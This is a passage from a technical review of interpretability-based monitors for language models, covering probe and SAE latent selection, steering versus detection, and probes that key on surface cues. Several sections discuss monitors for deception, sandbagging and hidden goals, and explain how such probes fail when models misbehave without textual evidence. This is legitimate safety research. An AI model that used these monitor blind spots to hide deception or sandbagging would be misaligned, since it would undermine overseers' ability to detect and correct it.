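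The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. Three models of different sizes, from two families, are a very small sample for establishing that stronger directions have larger effects. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is uncertain, because its interval includes the −4.8 points found in the larger Qwen model. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes an effect of that size, although 13 per cent of its replies in this experiment broke down into repetition, both with and without the ablation.

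Ablating a direction may also have no effect because the model encodes the same information along other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated single probe directions in a range of small networks, and a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. Llama-3.1-8B might therefore still use information about capitulation that lies along other directions. But a builder who chose the ablated direction because it beat the chance threshold would still be monitoring a correlate of the behaviour rather than a cause.

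### Differences between concepts and models

The direction that best detects a behaviour is sometimes, but not always, the one that controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the angle between the two directions. For output format the angle was close to zero, so the same direction could be used for both. For hallucination it was about 83 degrees, so the direction that best detected hallucination was almost unrelated to the one that changed it. The pattern held in three model families, but the angle did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered.

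A probe that works on unfamiliar prompts may still read a feature the model does not use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that indicated whether earlier gains or losses in a scenario had been realised, even on prompts unlike those used to find it. Steering along this direction did not reliably change how much risk the model chose to take.

How much a readable feature affects behaviour can also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether directions for the relation between a concept and its broader category can both reveal that relation and change the words a model predicts. The directions did both relatively well in two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often about as easy to read, but the directions only weakly influenced the model's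 predictions. A builder who has confirmed that a feature drives behaviour in one model would therefore need to repeat the test before relying on its counterpart in another.

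## Sparse autoencoder features chosen by when they fire

In their alignment ranking, Tiwari and colleagues judged SAE latents by their directions and ignored how strongly they were active. People who use SAEs usually instead choose latents by when they fire (have a value above zero) and ignore what the latents add to the activation.

In the simplest version, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, describes what they have in common, and picks the latent whose description fits the concept. A more systematic version compares two sets of prompts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives each latent the score

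C = share of task prompts on which it fires − share of neutral prompts on which it fires,

and keeps the 300 latents with the highest scores. This is the familiar difference in averages, applied to a variable that is 1 if the latent fires anywhere in the prompt and 0 otherwise. *CorrSteer* (2025) instead correlates each latent's value, while the model writes its answer, with whether the answer succeeds.

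Both methods then add an intervention. *Look Before You Steer* sets each of the 300 latents in turn to a fixed value and discards those that barely change the model's next-token probabilities. Without a step like this, choosing latents by when they fire gives no direct evidence of how they affect the model's output.

### Reading from the activation and writing to it

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, explain the gap by treating a latent as a pair of directions. The encoder direction eᵢ determines when latent i fires, because the latent's value is

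zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is a constant and σ is a function that sets most values to zero. The decoder direction vᵢ determines what the latent adds to the reconstructed activation, which is zᵢvᵢ. A list of the texts on which a latent fires depends on eᵢ but says nothing about vᵢ, or about what later layers do with it.

The two directions are closely aligned in the Gemma-2 SAEs that Liu and Deng studied, but even then, the effect of adding vᵢ depends on the rest of the model.

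Liu and Deng compared eᵢ with the model's input-token vectors and vᵢ with its output-token vectors to see what latents read and write. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in the early layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, such as variants of one word, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of latents that matched output tokens rose from almost zero at the start of the network to more than half in the last layer. The exact shares depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but the trend with depth held when they changed the thresholds.

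Other latents change where the model attends. Liu and Deng used the weights to find latents that should strongly affect what a token attends to in the next layer. Ablating one of these typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as ablating a comparable latent that fired at the same place. Such a latent may have no obvious connection to any word, so describing the texts on which it fires could leave out its role.

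### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two roles coincide in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each latent, they listed the 20 output tokens that best match its decoder direction, a technique known as the logit lens. They also took up to 100 sentences on which the latent fired strongly and noted the token in each where it fired most. If L is the list of 20 tokens and T is the set of tokens from the sentences, the input score is

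S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to produce a token from L. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and computed

P = (1 − r/|V|) p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. They then greatly increased the latent's value and computed P again. The output score S_out is the second P minus the first. Since the vocabulary is very large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the rise in that token's probability.

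They applied both scores to 100 randomly chosen latents per layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering with it did not visibly change the topic of the text. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluently about hair.

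A latent with a low output score can still affect the output. When Arad and colleagues steered very strongly with the "primary" latent, the model repeated the word "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". The latent changed the output, but not towards the tokens in its own list. It would count as a causal driver at that strength, under the definition used so far.

The scores also give little information about the middle layers, where both were low. Builders often place monitors there, as Kramár and colleagues did for cyberattacks. A middle-layer latent could contribute to deception over many later steps but score low on both measures because it doesn't promote any particular word.

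### Better steering after filtering

To test whether the output score finds useful latents, Arad and colleagues steered with each latent and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 without filtering, and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding random latents made no significant difference. Part of the improvement is to be expected, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

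A more independent test uses the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
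| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the filtered score was 1.9 times the unfiltered score at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe compares their filtered result with the scores Wu and colleagues had reported. The benchmark also pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent seems to discard its concept. The filtered average may therefore cover easier concepts than the averages for LoRA and prompting.

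Later work supports the general conclusion that it matters how latents are selected. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE latents can steer about as well as LoRA if people select and label them properly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

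### Interpretability as a guide to usefulness

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs whose latents fire in ways that are easier to describe are also more useful for steering. They compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from texts on which it fired, then predict from the description which new texts would make it fire. They measured usefulness with the AxBench steering score and averaged both measures over 100 latents per SAE.

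The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two averages was 0.298. Tau is the share of pairs that both averages put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is therefore also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This compares whole SAEs, so it does not show how well interpretability predicts the usefulness of individual latents within one SAE. The relation also varied with sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

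Wang and colleagues suggest choosing latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they used, confidence depends only on the most likely token, and the criterion is

ΔC = ln(p before) − ln(p after),

where p is the highest probability the model gives to any token, before and after it amplifies the latent. If this probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. They rank latents by the absolute value of ΔC, so a latent can score highly by making the model either more or less certain.

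| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 per cent over the output score, but the improvements calculated from the steering scores in the table are 41, 37 and 13 per cent. Some of the gain over no selection may also come from their procedure of trying several groups of high-ranking latents for each SAE and keeping the group that steered best.

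They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection (tau = −0.07). That tau compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best latents.

### Latents for individual names in GPT-2

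*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares the selectivity of single latents with their causal effect in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The task is to identify an indirect object. After "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Mary". The prompts use 16 names, and the model answered all of the initial test prompts correctly.

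Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on activations from layer 9 at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. For every name, at least one latent had an average activation of 30 or more when that name was the right answer and at most 7 when it was the giver's name. Someone choosing latents by when they fire would probably label these "Mary is the recipient", "Tom is the recipient" and so on.

The logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name, is used to measure causal effect. It averaged about 3.7. Ablating one of the ten most selective latents lowered it by an average of 0.67 when that latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. The latents therefore help produce the answer, but each contributes fairly little.

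Ablating fifteen name-selective latents together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, which reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 41:1 to about 28:1. The model still answered 98.4 per cent of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the answer. This is plausible because the fifteen latents account for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7 per cent for the whole SAE.

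The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence for redundancy than it may seem. Each latent mainly affects prompts about its own name, so removing fifteen may remove only one or two that matter for any given prompt. A fall of 0.67 from 3.7 would rarely change the answer anyway.

### The most selective latents had smaller effects

Munigety then compared ten of the latents by selectivity ratio, which is a latent's average value when its name is the answer divided by its average value when that name is the giver's. The table lists them in order of selectivity.

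| Name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in logit difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.56. An operator who could monitor only three latents and picked the most selective would choose Sid, Eve and Adam, whose ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.39 on average. Ablating the three latents with the largest effects, Jane, Tom and Mary, lowers it by 1.05 on average, but they rank fourth, eighth and ninth by selectivity, so the operator would miss all three.

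A likely reason is that the ratio depends heavily on its denominator. A latent that averages 40 when its name is the answer and 0.125 otherwise has a ratio of 320, while one that averages 45 and 5 has a ratio of 9. Ablation subtracts zᵢvᵢ, so its effect on prompts where the name is the answer depends on how strongly the latent fires on those prompts and on what the model does with vᵢ, not on how weakly the latent fires on other prompts. Ranking by the difference in averages would rank these two latents almost equally.

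The evidence for a negative relation is also weak. With ten latents, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.10. Removing three of them, Sid, Eve and Adam, changes the correlation to +0.49. Munigety writes that the three most selective latents have the three smallest effects, but in the table Dan has a smaller effect than Adam.

The effects were unstable. When Munigety measured them again on ordinary prompts in a later experiment, the effect of ablating the Sid latent rose from 0.34 to 0.85, the Adam latent's rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and the Mary latent's fell from 0.97 to 0.92. With the new figures, the gap between the most and least selective of the three latents nearly disappears.

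The ten latents correspond to ten different labels, whereas a builder who wants to know when the model will answer "Mary" would choose among latents that predict "Mary". Munigety's results show that strong selectivity does not guarantee a large effect, but not that more selective latents generally have smaller effects. The SAE was also small and trained on a single template, so its latents may differ from those of an SAE trained on varied text.

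### Selection by association in larger models

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the usual method more broadly. They studied GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, including recalling capitals, doing arithmetic and identifying indirect objects. They compared several ways of choosing up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on new prompts and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

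Their preferred method estimates the effect of an ablation from the model's gradients. At one token, the estimate is

−zᵢ(vᵢ·∇F),

where F is the log-probability of the answer, rescaled within each task, and ∇F is its gradient with respect to the activation. The full score adds this up over the tokens and averages over prompts. It combines how strongly the latent fires with how sensitive the answer is to its direction. The gradient ranking that Tiwari and colleagues tested left out zᵢ, which may help to explain why it did poorly.

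Sets chosen this way had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the weights of a linear probe, in every combination of model and task. They also beat sets chosen by the difference in averages in most combinations. This is the most direct evidence so far about the standard SAE ranking. However, Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their overall results, though before running it. A more elaborate association score, which accounts for dependence between latents, beat the gradient method on average in one of the four models.

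The two kinds of ranking can differ widely, as one example shows. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent ranked first by the elaborate association score barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation altered the activation four times as much. Guo and colleagues selected this case for illustration, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

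Some latents also affect the answer from token positions that a probe does not read. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a noticeable estimated effect, but a probe at the last token predicted almost no effect. Almost none of these latents ever fired at the last token, so anyone who records values only there would miss them, however good the selection score.

Latents chosen by association can still be important drivers of a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines latents associated with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Ablating the selected latents together reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of SAE. Ablating other latents that fired about as often and as strongly reduced accuracy less.

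### Firing that outlasts the causal effect

Even a latent with a confirmed effect may lose much of it when the prompts change. Munigety tested this by replacing the places and objects in the prompts, and separately by rewriting the sentence to say "it was Tom who handed" the object over. For comparison, Munigety measured the contribution of one attention head in layer 9 by copying its output from one prompt into another with different names. A value of 1 means that copying the output restored the whole difference in the model's answers.

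| Prompts | Contribution of the attention head | Average effect of ablating a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| New sentence structure | 0.96 | 0.42 |

With the new sentence structure, the latents still fired at 80 to 90 per cent of their original strength, but the effect of ablating them fell by more than half. The effect dropped from 0.85 to 0.08 for Sid, but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary. The attention head's contribution hardly changed, so the model still seems to have solved the task in much the same way. A latent firing on new prompts is therefore not enough to show that it still has the same effect on the model's behaviour.

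Munigety also tried eight names that the SAE had not seen in training, such as Anna and Peter. None of the ten selected latents was the most active for any of them. Instead, three other latents responded most strongly, each to two or more names. Selecting latents specific to the training names had excluded these more general ones.

### A monitor built from the name latents

Munigety also used each of the ten latents as a monitor that raises a flag when the latent's value exceeds a threshold. All ten had an AUROC of 1.00 on the original prompts. They still did after the changes in wording and sentence structure, even though the causal effect had halved.

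The test was easy, however. In the positive examples, the latent's name was the right answer, and the negative examples did not contain the name, so a text search for "Mary" would also have separated them perfectly. A harder test would have used negative examples in which Mary was present as the giver.

Munigety then estimated what such a monitor might save a company that uses a language model to draft replies to customers, where the model sometimes names the wrong person. The assumptions were that 2 per cent of drafts contain this error, that each missed error costs $50, and that each false alarm costs $0.42 of an employee's time. The expected cost per draft is

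0.02 × (1 − TPR) × $50 + 0.98 × FPR × $0.42,

where TPR is the share of errors the monitor catches and FPR is the share of correct drafts it wrongly flags. Without a monitor, the cost is $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. With the best threshold, the TPR rounds to 0.99 and the FPR to zero, and the unrounded figures give a cost of $8.96, a saving of 99.1 per cent.

Munigety states that the costs are assumptions, but the larger problem is that the 0.99 measures how often the latents recognised prompts in which their name was the answer, not how often they caught mistakes. A latent that fires when Mary is the correct recipient does not by itself show that the model is about to name someone else, so the saving does not estimate how well the monitor would work. The formula also omits the cost of reviewing drafts that the monitor flags correctly, which would add about $8 at the same rate and nearly double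 the total.

### Steering success and detection success

Most of these experiments judge a latent by the effect of changing it, whereas a monitor only reads its value. Different methods can suit these two uses. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that prompting was the best way to steer, while the difference in average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept. That difference steered poorly, scoring 0.322 and 0.158 at the two layers where prompting scored above 1. SAEs did poorly at both tasks in AxBench.

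A latent can steer a model well and still be useless to a monitor, because steering sets the latent's value artificially. The output score, for example, amplifies a latent on a neutral prompt where it might never fire on its own. If the latent also stays at zero on deceptive texts, a monitor cannot use it to detect deception at any threshold, even if amplifying it strongly pushes the model towards deceptive words. Conversely, an early-layer latent that reliably fires on requests for malware could be an excellent detector of those requests, even if amplifying it does not make the model write malware.

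## Surface cues that stand in for the behaviour

A feature can predict a behaviour well because it detects something that merely accompanied the behaviour in the labelled data, such as a phrase, a question format or an instruction in the system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation). If the surface cue is present whenever the behaviour is, features that detect the cue score at least as high as features that detect the behaviour, and can fill the list of selected features.

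Suppose a builder collects 1,000 deceptive answers by telling the model in the system prompt to lie, and 1,000 honest answers with an ordinary prompt. One latent fires on instructions to lie, so it fires in all the deceptive conversations and none of the honest ones. A second latent detects deception itself, but imperfectly, firing in 90 per cent of the deceptive conversations and 10 per cent of the honest ones. The first latent has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the second has a correlation of 0.8. No feature can have a higher correlation or more mutual information with the label than the first latent. Other latents that fire on the wording of the same prompt would score equally high, and if there are enough of them, the deception latent will not be among the features selected.

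Selecting by conditional dependence makes this problem worse. The first latent already determines the label, so the deception latent adds no further information about it. A search for the smallest sufficient set would therefore stop after one latent, and more data of the same kind would not help. If the model later deceives someone without an instruction to lie, the first latent stays at zero.

### SAE latents for reasoning

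In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in latents that seem to represent reasoning. They compared ordinary web text with written-out reasoning from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields. They took each latent's highest value in each 64-token excerpt and ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. This is the usual SAE ranking, corrected for scale. They kept the top 100 latents for each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

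Reasoning texts also contain stock words such as "wait" and "let", so a latent that fires on those words would rank highly. To test for this, Ma and colleagues found the words on which each latent fired most strongly and inserted typically three of them into web text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

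That range includes weak effects. Only 23 to 66 per cent of the latents had a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and in two older Gemma-2 models only 1 to 8 per cent did. Ma and colleagues also classified each latent by the insertion method that worked best, which favours a positive result. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words raised the latents' mean activation almost to its level on reasoning text, but the median reached less than half that level. Wording therefore explains much, but not all, of why these latents were selected.

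Ma and colleagues then tested 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each latent detected and try to prove that the latent did not detect reasoning. Gemini wrote texts without reasoning that made the latent fire strongly, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the latent almost stopped firing. It had up to ten rounds per latent and judged none of them to be a genuine reasoning latent. Many seemed to respond to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

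This test is very demanding, and even a useful detector might fail it. A few exceptions found by a deliberate search don't show how often a latent would be wrong on ordinary text. Running the same test on latents whose meaning is well established would show how many of them pass.

For a given model and layer, the two datasets shared only about 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. A ranking that found latents for reasoning in general should have produced more similar lists, even if the datasets involve different kinds of reasoning. Using a different score did not reduce the share of chosen latents that inserted words activated. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, that share was 90 per cent for latents chosen by Cohen's d, 95 per cent for AUROC and 96 per cent for how much more often a latent fired on reasoning.

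### Why sparsity may favour the cue

An SAE may also represent a cue more readily than the process it accompanies. Ma and colleagues model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The vector g differs from text to text and stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. Its squared length averages 1. Their idealised SAE has one latent for each of the k directions and chooses the values zᵢ that minimise

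‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

where λ sets the penalty on active latents. The best solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, so the SAE keeps 81 per cent of its squared length. The reasoning part has the same squared length on average, but it consists of many small coordinates, and the SAE loses more of it as their number grows.

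| Directions that share the reasoning part | Typical size of each coordinate | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

If reasoning is spread out like this, no latent represents it, so no ranking of latents could select one. But this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts have in common. If reasoning also had its own direction, the same in every text, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. An SAE could therefore miss a process in this way, but the argument doesn't establish whether reasoning is such a process.

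### Held-out sources

Researchers usually test a probe on held-out examples from the same datasets. The cue accompanies the behaviour in those examples too, so a probe that detects only the cue will pass. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of how well the cue predicts the behaviour in that source. A significance test can rule out chance as the explanation for the probe's score, but it can't show whether the probe detects the behaviour or just the cue.

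Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but on two other collections of harmful requests they detected only 0 to 31 per cent (HarmBench) and 0.4 to 43 per cent (AdvBench). They correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of harmless requests from a new source, so they failed mostly by classifying harmful requests as harmless.

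These figures depend on a fixed threshold. If scores shift between sources but harmful requests still rank above harmless ones, a new threshold would recover some of the lost performance. Measuring AUROC would have distinguished a shift in scores from a worse ranking.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on same-source tests was 84 to 100 per cent, usually above 95. This shows that a classifier can pass such a test using wording alone, but it does not show that the probes relied on wording.

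Their next test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in the harmful requests while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17 per cent. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

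Some of the rewritten requests are odd because GPT-4o was instructed to use words that resembled the originals. In one example, "launder money" became "lauder clothes". The probes may have been reacting partly to unnatural text, but together with the results on new sources, the rewrites are good evidence that the probes depended heavily on how requests were phrased.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time, including on the two collections where the probes failed. The information needed for a better monitor may therefore have been available. However, the question may cause a model to work out an answer that its activations would not contain if it had only read the request.

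### Filtered text

A monitor for deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) is most valuable when the text doesn't reveal the behaviour. But researchers often produce examples of the behaviour by instructing a model to misbehave, so the instruction appears in the text. The model may also state its plan while reasoning.

In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), Boxo and colleagues tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When they filtered out textual evidence of these behaviours, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

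The specially trained models may differ from the originals in other ways, so hidden cues may not account for the whole drop. An instruction to misbehave can also cause the behaviour as well as signal it, so a monitor that detects such instructions is useful where they occur. But it offers little protection against a model that misbehaves without them.

Filtering has to remove the evidence from the text the model processes. If a builder leaves an instruction in the prompt and only stops the probe from reading activations at the instruction's tokens, later activations can still carry information about the instruction.

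The opposite test keeps the cue and removes the behaviour. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on examples in which a model was openly sarcastic, recited a deceptive line as an actor or translated one. The probes often flagged these harmless examples. These flags are errors if the label is meant to be an intention to deceive, though some would be correct if the label were the presence of a false statement.

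### Matched formats

Testing a probe on data from a new source can show that it fails, but not why, because sources differ in many ways. Changing only the format can show whether the format is the cue the probe relies on.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a case where label and source could not be separated. They gave the model Qwen3-14B three sets of 250 problems, each from a different benchmark and each requiring a different kind of reasoning: deductive, inductive or abductive (finding the best explanation). A probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. They then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

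Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. The regression cannot support this, because each source contained just one kind of reasoning. Removing everything predictable from the source therefore also removes nearly all the difference in average activation between the three kinds of reasoning. A linear probe would then fall to chance even if it had originally detected only reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the length.

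The other evidence is also inconclusive. The probe remained almost perfect on the two benchmarks with four answer options, so the number of options cannot be the only cue. Adding the difference between two kinds of reasoning to the activations worked no better than adding random directions, but this test used at most 15 problems. The experiment does show that 100 per cent accuracy was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, since the probe could have achieved it by recognising the benchmark.

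A crossed design avoids this difficulty by including every combination of label and format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied it to probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user prompts as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from another benchmark as casual test prompts. The table shows how often a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified each group as a test.

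| Prompts | Trained on the usual two groups | Trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe tracked the format in every group. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout of a benchmark question rather than its style.

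Training on all four groups may not fix the problem, because the test prompts came from the same four groups and a probe could score well by learning to recognise each group separately. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Researchers wrote those prompts to test models, so the second probe had probably learned something narrower than whether a prompt is a test. A crossed design therefore still needs test prompts from a source that wasn't used in training.

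### Training data that breaks the link

Probe builders can also use these controls when they collect training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled about 163,000 conversations from 28 kinds of source to train probes that detect when a model states something it believes to be false. They balanced the labels and controlled for conversation length and number of messages.

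About three quarters of the conversations come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added. In a typical example, the model has answered a question and the user asks whether the answer was accurate. The model lies if it replies "no" after a true answer or "yes" after a false one. The label is therefore an XOR of the first answer's truth and the reply, so a probe that detects only false-sounding text in the first answer would do no better than chance.

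Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested whether the probes worked when the text did not show whether a model was lying. They used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them was lying. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording cannot explain this result, though other differences between the two models might have contributed.

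A second comparison, made within each model, was between denials of its real goal and denials of goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models. It was lowest, at 0.63, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal. The rise would also be expected if the probe still depends partly on textual evidence.

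These results are much better than the 0.51 that Boxo and colleagues found for hidden sandbagging, so reliance on surface cues is not inevitable. It is hard to tell what caused the difference, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used not only more varied training data but also different models, follow-up questions and, for their best results, a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once.

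## Testing features by intervention, and what the tests miss

A builder can also choose features by changing each one and measuring the effect on the output. This exposes features that correlate with the label but don't affect the output, which a ranking by dependence on the label would keep. But a feature that drives the behaviour can still score near zero, often because another feature can produce the same behaviour.

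### Ablation, patching, steering and gradients

An ablation test measures how much removing a feature changes a number that summarises the output, such as the logit difference between two answers. Setting part of an activation to zero can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, so researchers often substitute the average over a dataset. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that zero makes more sense for SAE latents, because it is their default value. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it doesn't require tuning the strength of the intervention.

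Activation patching copies a value from one run into another, like the interchange interventions in the network that adds three digits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter copies part of the activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". This shows where the model handles the landmark, because the prompts differ only in the landmark. But if a deceptive prompt and an honest one also differ in format, patching may find features that respond to the format.

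Steering usually takes more work per feature than ablation, because someone has to choose a strength and, if the outcome is text, generate and judge that text.

All three methods take a lot of computation when there are thousands of features to test. In an SAE with 512,000 latents, of which 64 are active on each token, a text of 100 tokens could activate up to 6,400 different latents. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, but testing each active latent separately on 1,000 such texts would still take up to 6.4 million runs of the model. Gradient attribution, which Guo and colleagues used to rank latents, estimates all the effects together from one forward and one backward pass per text.

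The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the latent, which may partly explain why the gradient-only ranking that Tiwari and colleagues tested did poorly. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradients can miss important components when attention is saturated, so that a tiny change does almost nothing although a large one would matter, or when positive and negative effects cancel. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) suggests a compromise in which every component is screened with gradients and only the estimates that look unreliable are corrected.

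### Necessity, sufficiency and the OR example

Patching can go in two directions. Copying a feature's value from an honest run into a deceptive one ("noising") tests whether the feature is necessary for the deception. Copying it from the deceptive run into the honest one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to produce the deception. Ablation also tests necessity, while steering is closer to a test of sufficiency.

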